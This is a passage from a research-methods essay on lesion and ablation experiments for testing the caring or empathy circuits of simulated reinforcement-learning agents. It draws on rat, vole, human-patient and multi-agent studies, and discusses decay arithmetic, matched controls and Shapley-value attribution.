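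Whether a component is replaced with zero or with an average sometimes makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed groups of components in five language models across six tasks, then repeated the work with averages and reached the same conclusions. Checking a result with a second substitute takes little extra work and may simply confirm the first result.

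### Checking that the lesion did what it should

A lesion may do harm merely by disturbing the network, whatever the part was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers with 50,000 pictures. They replaced each block's output with its average and compared the damage with that from a scrambled change of the same size at the same point. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two changes did nearly equal damage, with an average difference in accuracy between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, allowing for the margin of error. But removing a single block from this model lowers accuracy by only about a third of a point on average, so any difference was likely to be small. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, replacing a block's output with its average did up to 4.2 points more harm than the scrambled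 change.

The friend/enemy parameter is a single number, so it can't be scrambled. An experimenter could instead change the agent's reward by the same total amount as the lesion did, but at moments unrelated to its partner. If helping falls just as much, the original lesion may only have disrupted the agent's general motivation.

A lesion may also disable something other than the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to switch off one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed values after the model had already mixed the heads' outputs together. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct lesion (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

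A similar mistake is easy to make in the social circuit. Code that sets the total reward to zero whenever a partner is present also removes the reward for eating in company. To catch such errors, Huang runs automatic tests before the experiment to check that the lesion changes the intended signal but not neighbouring ones.

### Before or after learning

An experimenter can remove a part before the agent has learned anything or once it is an adult. If the agent is an adult, the experimenter must also decide whether it keeps learning after the removal.

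Removing a part before learning tests whether an agent can learn to care without it. Other parts may adapt to its absence as the agent learns, so even if caring develops, intact agents may still rely on the part.

Removing a part from an adult agent whose learning is frozen tests whether the agent needs that part to express the caring it already has. This works for parts the agent uses as it acts, such as the one that infers another's feelings. We learn almost nothing about reward this way, because reward works mainly by changing what the agent learns. An agent that acts on stored values will behave exactly as before if its reward is removed while learning is off, though one that tries out imagined plans on the circuit before choosing might change its behaviour at once.

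If learning stays on, the experiment tests whether the agent needs the part to keep caring, and the result depends heavily on how long the experimenter waits.

### How a learned desire fades

On Byrnes's account, a desire disappears once it stops predicting reward, and a standard learning rule shows how long that takes. Let *v* be the value the agent has learned to place on helping a friend, *r* the reward it actually receives, and *α* the learning rate:

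*v* ← *v* + *α*(*r* − *v*)

Once the experimenter removes the reward, *r* is zero and each update multiplies *v* by 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.05, *v* after *n* updates is 0.95ⁿ times its value at removal, which is 77% after five updates, about half after 14 and about 5% after 60.

This decline may not affect behaviour at first. Suppose the agent helps whenever *v* is above the cost of helping, which is 0.3 times *v*'s original value. It will help every time until the 24th update, and then stop. A test that ended after 20 updates would show the agent helping every time, so the reward would look unnecessary.

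At a learning rate *α*, a value takes about 3/*α* updates to fall to 5% of its starting level, so the test should run for at least that many updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, the value halves in 69 updates and falls to 5% in about 300.

Byrnes expects fading to be fast. In *Against empathy-by-default* he writes that the motivation from unrewarded empathy "doesn't even last five minutes". His example in *Social drives 1* is an activity you like that turns out to be thoroughly unpleasant and embarrassing, which you might try once more but probably not ten times. But this example involves punishment, which works faster than a missing reward. If *v* starts at 1 and *r* is −1, the value turns negative after 14 updates, when a merely unrewarded desire would still be at about half strength.

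The decay depends on the number of updates rather than the time elapsed, so an agent that rarely meets its friend will keep its desire for a long time. If *v* changes only when the agent helps, it stops falling as soon as the agent stops helping. In the example, *v* would stay at 0.29, and the agent would start helping again if the cost fell slightly.

The reward may also continue after the lesion. If the experimenter removes the innate detectors from an adult, the presence predictor can still recognise a friend and trigger reward. Suppose this reward also shrinks by 5% at each update. The value of helping then takes 34 updates to halve instead of 14, and is still 19% of its original level after 60. If nothing corrects the predictor, the desire to help may never fade. Praise or payment for helping would have a similar effect, because *v* settles at the level of whatever reward remains.

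Finally, something might protect the desire from further learning. Byrnes allows for this in *Against empathy-by-default*, provided someone can specify the mechanism. In *Social drives 1* he acknowledges that some learning in the brain happens once and then stops, as in filial imprinting, where a young animal becomes attached to a parent. If caring worked like that, removing the reward before the learning happened would prevent caring, but removing it from an adult would change nothing.

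### What lesions in animals and people add

Testing early can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a part seems necessary when it is not. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex in five rats with a drug, performance collapsed. Rats with permanent damage to a larger area performed as well as before when tested five to ten days after surgery. One rat had both procedures, and it failed under the drug but succeeded ten days after the lesion.

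The same thing happened in zebra finches. Silencing a small area called Nif in five birds reduced their courtship song to something like a young bird's babbling. Five other birds, whose Nif was destroyed, didn't sing for two days, but their song was almost normal when they started again. To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain in four birds while recording from HVC, the song area it feeds. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. The birds had not needed to relearn their song. Neurons in HVC probably adjusted their own sensitivity in response to the loss of input.

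Most artificial networks cannot make such an adjustment while learning is frozen, so the initial disruption from a lesion does not fade. A deficit in a frozen agent may mean that the behaviour depended on the missing part, or only that the rest of the network works badly on the unfamiliar input (spoofing). Recovery after learning is turned back on is also ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that it may mean the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area took over. An experimenter could separate these by first letting the lesioned agent learn without any social encounters. If it helps as soon as it meets a partner again, it cannot have relearned to help from new encounters.

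Research on prairie voles shows that the effect of removing a part can depend greatly on whether it is removed before birth or in adulthood. These rodents form lasting bonds with a mate, and for years the hormone oxytocin seemed essential to these bonds. According to a review, *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, oxytocin infused into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented the preference from forming.

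In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After seven days with a mate, males and females of all three lines preferred to huddle with that mate over a stranger. The voles may have compensated for the missing receptor as they developed, or the drugs in the earlier studies may have acted on other receptors too. Berendzen and colleagues found no rise in oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin, but could not rule out subtler compensation.

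Vole mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups than normal mothers. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* found that females without the receptor were less sociable than normal when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, while males without it were more sociable towards an unfamiliar female. Testing only whether the voles formed a bond would have missed these differences.

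The early vole studies used drugs in adults, while the later ones removed a gene before birth. Since both the method and the timing changed, nobody can tell from these studies alone which difference mattered. In a simulation, an experimenter can find out by applying the same lesion at both ages.

Early damage can impair social behaviour more than damage in adulthood. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, studied two adults who had suffered frontal damage before the age of 16 months. Like people injured as adults, they behaved very badly towards others despite normal basic intelligence. Unlike those people, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, apparently because they had never learned the rules. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, likewise found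 that people with early damage to this region were more willing to endorse breaking moral rules or harming others for their own gain. Such patients are rare, and because their damage was in the cortex, their cases are better evidence about the timing of lesions than about the innate circuit.

### A rule for choosing

When to remove a part should depend on the decision the result will inform. A designer deciding whether to build a part into an agent needs to know what happens when it is missing from the start. A designer worried that the part will break in use should remove it from a trained agent, with learning on or off to match how the agent will be deployed. In other cases, freezing learning is a diagnostic step that separates the parts an agent uses while acting from those that only affect its learning.

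An experimenter studying a breakdown should replace the part's output with whatever the broken part would send, which might be zero, noise or its last value repeated. To study what a part does, the experimenter should cut only its connection to the circuit and run the lesion with two substitutes that mean different things, usually zero and its average output. If the results differ, the experimenter should report both.

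When learning is on, measurements should start immediately after the lesion and continue for at least 3/*α* updates, or longer if the behaviour is still changing. Testing nine parts with three timings, two substitutes and twenty random starts takes 1,080 runs, not counting controls or combinations of lesions.

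## Measuring what the removal changed

An agent that helps less after a lesion may have lost its concern for its partner, or it may have become slow, bad at finding food or indifferent to all rewards. Researchers who study brain damage in animals and people also have to tell these causes apart, and their experiments supply most of the controls a simulation needs.

### A partner and a toy

The amygdala is a structure deep in the temporal lobe that plays a part in emotion. In *Basolateral amygdala lesions abolish mutual reward preferences in rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2016) damaged one area of it to test whether rats need that area when they choose food for another rat. An "actor" rat entered one of two compartments and received three sugar pellets in either. If it entered one of them, a partner in the maze opposite also received three pellets, so the actor could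 feed its partner without getting fewer pellets itself.

The researchers injected twelve actor rats with a toxin that destroyed the area. Another ten had sham surgery, in which the researchers lowered the needle to the same spot but injected only a harmless solution. Both groups went through anaesthesia, drilling and recovery, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. The people who tested the rats did not know which ones had lesions.

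Each actor also did the task opposite a toy rat. Pellets still fell into the toy's compartment, so an actor that merely liked the smell or sound of extra food would have favoured the toy as well. The researchers always sent the partner to the compartment facing the actor's, so the actor could not use its choice to get closer to the partner or avoid it. They then scored how much each rat's choices changed between the two conditions:

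social bias = 100 × (*P* − *T*) / *T*

Here *P* is the percentage of choices that fed the partner and *T* the percentage that fed the toy. A rat that fed its partner on 60% of trials and the toy on 50% would score +20.

Five of the ten sham rats reliably favoured the partner and the other five were indifferent. Of the twelve rats with damage, only one favoured the partner, four were indifferent, and seven chose the shared reward less often with the partner than with the toy. The damaged rats chose the shared reward less often than the sham rats when paired with the partner, but about as often when paired with the toy.

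The article gives a *t* value of 2.00 for the difference in social bias, with a probability below 0.01, but that *t* value would normally mean a probability of about 0.06. The 2.00 is probably a misprint, because a closely related test on the same rats (*F* = 8.70) supports a probability below 0.01.

The damaged rats could still pursue rewards for themselves. When each rat chose alone between three pellets and six, both groups preferred six and chose it equally often, even though the researchers kept changing which side had more. The groups also had similar body weights, and neither group moved faster towards one option than the other.

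These results make a general loss of motivation unlikely, but they don't show that healthy rats care about their partners. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues suggest that an actor learns from its partner's signals, such as ultrasonic calls that are pleasant or unpleasant to hear, and that the damaged rats no longer responded to these signals. An agent that didn't care about its partner, but found the partner's pleasant calls rewarding, could lose its preference in the same way.

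### Patients with damage elsewhere

Researchers can't give human patients sham brain surgery, so they compare patients who have damage in the region being studied with patients whose damage lies elsewhere. One team compared 25 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with 15 people who had damage in other areas and 40 who had no brain damage.

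On each trial, participants could rest for one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The money went to the participant on half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half. The trials were otherwise identical, so the trials that paid the participant served as the matched task.

The patients with ventromedial damage earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere. Most of the damage came from bleeding around the brain, which can have many lasting effects, so a comparison with healthy people alone would have left other explanations open. The patients with damage elsewhere had mostly had the same kind of bleeding, yet they earned about as much for the stranger as healthy people did.

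The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as the other patients and healthy people did. Because a test may find no significant difference when it has too few participants, the researchers also checked how strongly the data supported there being no difference. In the comparison with the other patients, the data were three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the comparison with healthy people, they were only twice as likely, which is too little evidence to tell whether the groups differed.

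The patients also had the strength to help. After choosing to work, they reached the required force on 95% of trials for themselves but only 87% for the stranger. Healthy people reached it on about 97% for both. An experimenter who recorded only the decisions to help would have missed this part of the deficit.

The same lesion can have both a general effect and a social one, and the experimenter has to estimate both. At the easiest level of effort, patients with ventromedial damage accepted 81% of the offers to work, compared with 92% for healthy people. Effort also influenced the patients' choices less than it influenced healthy people's, regardless of who benefited.

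Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, added trials that benefited nobody. Participants learned which of two symbols earned points 75% of the time and which earned them 25% of the time. The points became money for the participant, money for a stranger, or nothing. The study included 28 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. It drew on the same database of 453 neurological patients as the handle experiment, so many of the patients probably took part in both.

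Healthy people learned as well when the stranger benefited as when nobody did. Patients with ventromedial damage learned worse when the stranger benefited, choosing the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. A general learning problem does not explain this, since they could learn when nobody benefited.

The extra trials also revealed a change in how the patients learned for themselves. Both comparison groups learned better for themselves than for nobody, but the patients with ventromedial damage did not. Gueguen and colleagues could not have seen this with only self and stranger trials, which provide no neutral baseline.

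### Lesions with opposite effects

In the handle experiment, the effect also depended on where in the region the damage was. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. Damage further to the side was associated with the reverse, compared with damage elsewhere in the region. A general impairment could explain the reduced willingness to help, but probably not the increase.

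The evidence for the increase is weaker, because that analysis compared the 25 patients with ventromedial damage only with one another, so it does not show that the damage made anyone kinder than a healthy person. The researchers also caution against drawing a sharp line between the two areas.

Simulated lesions are best kept small, because the effects of routines removed together can cancel out. For example, one routine might move the friend/enemy parameter towards "friend" after a good experience, and another might move it towards "enemy" after a bad one. Removing both might leave the average amount of helping unchanged, even if removing either one alone would change it a lot.

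Two lesions with opposite deficits can also form a double dissociation, like the one between emotional and cognitive empathy. The rat study has only half of this pattern. A rat gets more food by choosing six pellets over three but gets nothing extra for feeding a partner, so it has less reason to concentrate on the partner task. A slight loss of attention or motivation might therefore affect that task first. A lesion that impaired the choice between three and six pellets but left the partner task intact would be strong evidence against this explanation.

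An experimenter could try to produce a double dissociation in an agent with the compassion / spite circuit. Silencing the signal for another's feelings should stop the agent from helping but leave its own foraging intact. If the reward for its own food is removed instead, the agent should neglect itself but still feed its partner. The experimenter would have to keep the agent's energy topped up in this second test so that hunger doesn't disable it.

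### Controls for an artificial agent

The controls from these studies carry over to simulation with some changes.

| Control | Version for an artificial agent | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact copy | The same starting weights, surroundings and random numbers, with no lesion | The agent would have changed anyway |
| Lesion of equal size elsewhere | Silence as many units, of similar activity, outside the circuit | Any damage this large reduces helping |
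| Toy | An object that accepts food but has no needs | The agent likes delivering food for its own sake |
| Paid delivery | A bin that earns the agent reward when filled | The agent can no longer find, carry or deliver food |
| Many random starts | Train and lesion a new agent each time | The result is an accident of one run |
| Double dissociation | Find a lesion with the opposite pattern of deficits | One task is simply more sensitive to damage |

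Rats fed the toy fairly often because they gave up nothing by doing so, but an artificial agent that has to carry food across a room may never feed a toy. A lesion can't reduce a rate that is already zero, so feeding the toy can't be used to test whether the agent can still deliver food. The experimenter can test this by rewarding the agent for filling a bin, and should adjust the reward until intact agents fill the bin about as often as they help a partner.

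Suppose intact agents take 80% of their opportunities to help and 80% of their opportunities to fill the bin. After the lesion, they take 40% and 70%. Helping has fallen by 40 percentage points and bin-filling by 10, so the estimated social deficit is 30 points. If intact agents had filled the bin 99% of the time, that task might have been too easy to reveal a general impairment, in which case the subtraction would overestimate the social deficit.

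The toy also must not trigger the circuit. A toy with a face, for example, might switch on the same flag as a real partner, so the experimenter should record the flag during toy trials and change the toy if the flag comes on.

The lesioned agent and its intact copy become less closely matched as a run continues, which makes the copy a less perfect control. They start with identical random numbers, but once they make different choices they enter different situations, and the same random number no longer produces the same event. This is one reason to repeat the comparison from many starts, even when the first pair shows a clear difference.

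### Removing coupling from simulated agents

The experiments of Yoshida and Man are a close simulated counterpart to these studies. Their agents try to keep their energy at a healthy level. Each has a drive, *D*, which measures how far it is from that level, and it receives reward when the drive falls:

reward = *β* × (*D* before − *D* after)

The constant *β* only sets the scale. The agents learned by reinforcement in three environments.

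The first environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each is either well fed or hungry. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and then stays hungry until it eats. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The episode ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

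The second environment is a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. Energy now varies continuously, falling by 0.003 at each step and rising by 0.1 with each item of food. The third is a two-dimensional field where both agents can move, gather food and share it. Either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food.

Yoshida and Man varied two parts of the agent, which gives four conditions. They ran each condition twenty times.

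| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's need adds to its own drive | Result in food sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shares often, including when the Partner is well fed |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shares, with better timing |

The second part is the homeostatic coupling. With it, the Possessor's drive becomes:

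*D* = *D*_possessor + 0.5 × *D*_partner

In all three environments, agents without coupling did not learn to help, whether or not they could see their partner's need. Agents with coupling learned to help even when they could not see the need, and seeing it improved their timing.

A simple count of helpful acts can mislead, as the timing result shows. Affective agents passed food to a hungry Partner about as many times as selfish agents did. But the affective agents shared far more overall, so their Partner was seldom hungry and they had few chances to feed it when it was hungry. An experimenter should divide the number of helpful acts by the number of opportunities, and also record how often the partner is in need.

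*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) reported the same three environments and four conditions. It is a first version of this work, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

### One choice worked by hand

In the food-sharing environment, an agent's drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable its state is. Being well fed has a desirability of 0.95, which gives a drive of −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and being hungry has a desirability of 0.05, which gives a drive of −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00.

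Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it is certain to stay well fed, and the Partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes well fed, but the Possessor has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

| Action | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
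|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The agent prefers the lower total, so it eats when there is no coupling and shares when the coupling is 0.5. When the agent looks one step ahead, sharing is better in this situation at any coupling above 0.1, which is the Possessor's own chance of becoming hungry. Halving the coupling to 0.25 would therefore leave the choice unchanged.

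With coupling, the Possessor still feeds itself first when both agents are hungry, because eating leaves a total of 1.55 and passing leaves 3.02. It should also eat when both are well fed, because its own risk of hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's.

The same arithmetic may explain why affective agents share so freely. A well-fed Possessor that cannot see the Partner's state does better by sharing if the Partner has more than a one in nine (about 11%) chance of being hungry. That chance is 10% one step after the Partner last received food and 19% after two. An agent that looked one step ahead would therefore share after only two steps, when the Partner would usually still be well fed.

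### How much the design decides

The calculation also shows a weakness in the food-sharing result. Eating is always the better choice for a selfish Possessor, as Yoshida and Man note in their analysis. Passing food only adds a risk of hunger, and the Partner can never reciprocate. The experiment therefore confirms that the learning algorithm finds the best policy, but the need for coupling follows from the rules of the environment.

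A selfish Possessor gains nothing by keeping the Partner alive to prolong the episode, because it receives reward only when its drive falls, and its drive stays constant once it is well fed and eats at every step. A reward at every step for being well fed would have given it a selfish reason to prevent the Partner's starvation, and it might then have shared without coupling.

The two-dimensional field is a fairer test, because a selfish agent might need its partner to rescue it after an accident and so has some incentive to help. But the incentive is weak, because the chance of an accident is 0.05% at each step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and the agents value a reward 100 steps away at only 37% of an immediate one. The selfish agents did not help in the field, which is some evidence that coupling matters, but they might help if the incentive were stronger.

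Episode length, the main measure of success, does not show which agent failed, because an episode ends when either agent gets into trouble. Removing the coupling stops the Possessor from sharing food. If an experimenter instead removed the Possessor's own drive, the Possessor would pass food at every step and starve. Episodes would be short in both cases, but separate counts of eating and passing would show the double dissociation.

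In the row of five positions, a Partner that starts at its ideal energy and receives no food reaches the lower limit after about 333 steps (1/0.003). Agents with cognitive empathy alone lasted between 295 and 368 steps on average. This is close to 333, and the Possessor could feed itself, so the episodes probably ended because the Partner starved.

All of these removals were made before learning. They show that agents did not learn to help without coupling, but not whether trained agents would stop helping if they lost it.

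### An untrained decoder

In a further experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its outward expression. A fixed network computed each agent's expression, a set of five numbers, from its energy in the same way. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. Byrnes's feeling predictor works in a similar way.

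Yoshida and Man then left the decoder untrained, with its random initial settings. They also let the Possessor see the Partner's state, either as the raw expression or as the decoded energy. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Decoder | What the Possessor sees | Cognitive only | Affective only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
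| Trained | Raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2147 ± 558 | 2625 ± 499 |
| Trained | Decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | | 2812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | Raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1628 ± 795 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Untrained | Decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | | 1182 ± 791 |

The affective agents receive neither form of the Partner's state, so they have one result for each decoder. With a trained decoder, they survived six times as long as agents with cognitive empathy alone. Adding cognitive empathy raised the average survival time further, but the intervals overlap, so these figures don't establish that it prolonged survival.

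Leaving the decoder untrained cut survival by more than half in agents with both kinds of empathy. In agents with affective empathy alone, average survival fell by about a quarter, but the intervals are wide enough that this could easily be chance. In every case, agents with coupling and an untrained decoder still survived much longer than agents without coupling.

Yoshida and Man did not expect this and leave it largely unexplained. It did not happen in the food-sharing environment, so they suggest it may depend on energy being continuous. One possible reason is that a random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's expression, so in some runs feeding the Partner may happen to lower the decoded need. The agent would then receive reward for helping, even though its estimate of the Partner's energy was wrong.

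If so, leaving the decoder untrained is a poor way to simulate its absence. An experimenter could remove the decoder completely by fixing its output at a constant. Nothing the Possessor did would then change its estimate of the Partner's need, so coupling could not reward it for helping.

### How many agents to test

The intervals in the table are wide because the runs varied greatly in length. For the agents with both kinds of empathy and an untrained decoder, an interval of ± 802 over twenty runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, more than the average of 1,125. No run can last fewer than zero steps, so a few long runs must have raised the average. For example, sixteen runs of 300 steps and four of about 4,400 would give almost the same average and interval.

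In that example, a fifth of the agents would still be able to keep their partner alive after the lesion and the rest would not, so no agent would resemble the average. The experimenter should therefore plot every run and report how many agents still help, as Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues did when they classified individual rats.

Twenty runs can also miss substantial effects. The affective agents with a trained decoder had a standard deviation of about 1,200 steps. With that much variation, twenty runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of roughly 1,060 steps, half their average. Detecting a fall of a quarter with the same reliability would take about 80 runs per group.

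A run here means a separately trained agent or pair. Testing one trained agent in a thousand episodes measures that agent precisely but does not show how another would turn out. In the two-dimensional field, both agents share one network, so each pair counts as one observation.

### Silencing units in trained agents

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues in Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice. They divided each animal's activity into a part that varied together with its partner's and a part unique to that animal. Similar shared activity developed in artificial agents as they learned to interact. After the agents had learned, the researchers silenced the components that contributed to this shared activity, and the agents'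 social actions fell substantially.

Zhang and colleagues' mouse study is a good model for choosing control lesions. They removed neurons from the recordings by computer and recalculated how closely the two brains' activity matched. Among inhibitory neurons, removing those that responded to social behaviour reduced the match, while removing those that responded to other behaviour increased it. They also removed neurons at random for comparison. Because the analysis removed neurons only from the recordings, it identifies which cells contribute to the shared activity but not which cells the behaviour depends on.

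An experimenter could apply the same three removals to a trained agent and watch its behaviour. If silencing the shared components reduced social actions much more than silencing an equal number of other units, lesion size could not explain the difference. Counting non-social actions as well would show whether the agent had become less active overall.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied cooperation that benefits both sides. Pairs of mice received water only if the two animals poked their noses into separate ports at nearly the same time. The researchers narrowed the permitted gap from 3 seconds to 0.75 seconds, and 76% of the pairs learned to coordinate better than chance. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, reduced their success and made their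 timing less precise.

Pairs of artificial agents learned a similar task. Like the mice, they learned to wait when their partner was far away. Some units in their networks came to represent the decision to wait and others the decision to proceed. Selectively disrupting these units impaired cooperation.

The controls for the mice are worth copying because they test what the cooperation depends on:

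- An opaque divider hid the partner from view, and coordination fell. The mice were therefore using information about each other, not just poking at regular intervals.
- When each mouse received water for any poke, coordination fell to chance. It required a shared reward, not merely company.
- When only one mouse needed to coordinate, that mouse also performed at chance. Copying a partner that had no reason to cooperate was not enough.

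In the two conditions with changed rewards, the mice poked slightly more often than before, so they had not lost interest in the task. An experimenter could change artificial agents' rewards in the same way and repeat the lesion under each reward rule.

The mice and the agents all gained from cooperating in this task, so they didn't need to care about their partners to do it. The "hold" and "proceed" units are therefore evidence about coordination, not compassion. The mouse result is harder to interpret because the anterior cingulate cortex is also involved in pain, reward and emotion. According to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Hong's earlier work found that the same region regulates how mice help others in pain. A lesion there could affect helping and coordination for different reasons, so each behaviour needs to be tested with its own matched task.

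### Removing the choice of partner

Cooperation can also depend on conditions outside the agent, such as how partners are assigned. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learning agents could either cooperate or defect (exploit the other's cooperation). Averaged over 14 runs, agents that could choose their partners mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes, while agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never developed a cooperative strategy.

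Random pairing abolished the agents' cooperation without damaging anything inside them. A lesion could also reduce an agent's helping indirectly, by making it less attractive as a partner. Others might then stop choosing it, leaving it with nobody to help. The experimenter can check for this by assigning partners in some trials and comparing the results with trials in which agents choose their own partners.

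In other settings, agents can cooperate without choosing their partners, but choosing makes cooperation more robust. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that learned whether to cooperate, but not which neighbours to interact with, still cooperated when the dilemma was mild. They switched entirely to defection only when a parameter for the dilemma's strength reached 1.25. Agents that also learned to select their neighbours maintained full cooperation over a wider range of that parameter.

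A test at one mild setting could have missed this difference. Two agents that help equally often when helping requires little sacrifice may stop at very different levels of sacrifice. After a lesion, the experimenter should therefore increase the required sacrifice in steps and record the level at which each agent stops helping.

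## Finding parts that back each other up

Even with good controls, an experimenter who removes one part at a time can miss a part that matters, because another part may do the same job.

### A circuit with two overlapping parts

In the pseudocode for Byrnes's circuit, the flag for another person comes on if either an innate detector or the presence predictor fires, so these parts can back each other up. Suppose a trained agent has a friend in view, its learning is frozen, and it tries out imagined plans on the circuit before it acts. Call the innate detectors A, the presence predictor B, and the gated signal for the other person's feelings C. The agent helps as long as it has C and at least one of A and B.

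A lesion scores 1 if it stops the helping and 0 if it doesn't. Removing parts A, B and C one at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, but removing A and B together also scores 1. The helping therefore depends on all three parts. Single lesions miss A and B because each can back up the other.

The Shapley value does give A and B some credit. We calculate it by starting with an agent that has none of the three parts, adding them one at a time, and crediting the part whose addition starts the helping. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over the six possible orders.

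| Order of arrival | Part that starts the helping |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B get it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, which add up to 1, the total amount of helping.

The overlap exists only in the trained agent. B learns from A's signal, so an agent that never had A will not develop a working B. Single lesions made before learning give A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. So two parts can back each other up in an adult even though one of them was essential during development.

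### What the averages hide

Each removal in this circuit either stops the helping or leaves it intact, so a Shapley value of 1/6 does not describe the result of any lesion. Very different circuits can also have the same values. If C produced two thirds of the helping by itself, and A and B each added a sixth, the Shapley values would again be 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. Discarding the two low-scoring parts would leave two thirds of the helping in that circuit, but none in the original one.

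The experimenter should therefore report the pairwise lesions beside the averages. A simple measure is the excess loss:

excess loss = loss without both parts − loss without the first − loss without the second

For A and B, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so each made up for the loss of the other. For A and C, it is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, because removing C alone stopped all the helping.

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) describes a pairwise measure that also averages over the presence or absence of the other parts. The measure is the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single part, minus the sum of the Shapley values each member has when the other is missing. A negative result indicates overlap, and a positive one means the two parts achieve more together than separately.

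In the example, A and B joined together still need C, so the pair's value is 1/2. With B missing, the behaviour needs both A and C, so they share the credit equally and A's value is 1/2. B's value with A missing is also 1/2. The interaction between A and B is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. The same calculation for A and C gives 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2. Unlike the Shapley values, these interactions show that A and B are alternatives and that each works with C.

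### Shapley analysis of lesions

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a joint payoff among the members of a group. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan and colleagues (2004) applied it to lesions and named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They demonstrated it on a simulation of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey and on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

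The experimenter lists the removable parts and chooses one measure of behaviour, such as the share of opportunities in which the agent helps. The next step is to put the parts in a random order, add them one at a time, and measure the behaviour after each addition. The change goes to the credit of the part just added. After many orders, the average credit for each part estimates its Shapley value:

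*φ*ᵢ = average over orders of [*v*(earlier parts and *i*) − *v*(earlier parts)]

Here *v* is the behaviour measured with only the listed parts in place. A part that never changes the behaviour gets a value of zero, and two interchangeable parts get equal values. The values add up to the difference between the intact agent and the agent with every part removed. If some helping remains after every part is removed, as Millidge's theory predicts, no part's value includes it.

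Eight parts have 40,320 possible orders but only 256 combinations, so an experimenter who has measured every combination can calculate the values exactly. Larger networks require sampling. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored 17,216 filters (small feature detectors) in the image classifier Inception-v3. To save time, they stopped measuring once too many filters were missing for the network to work, and concentrated their samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the work about tenfold.

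Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain the network after each lesion, because that would have taken far too much computation, so their scores apply only to the finished network.

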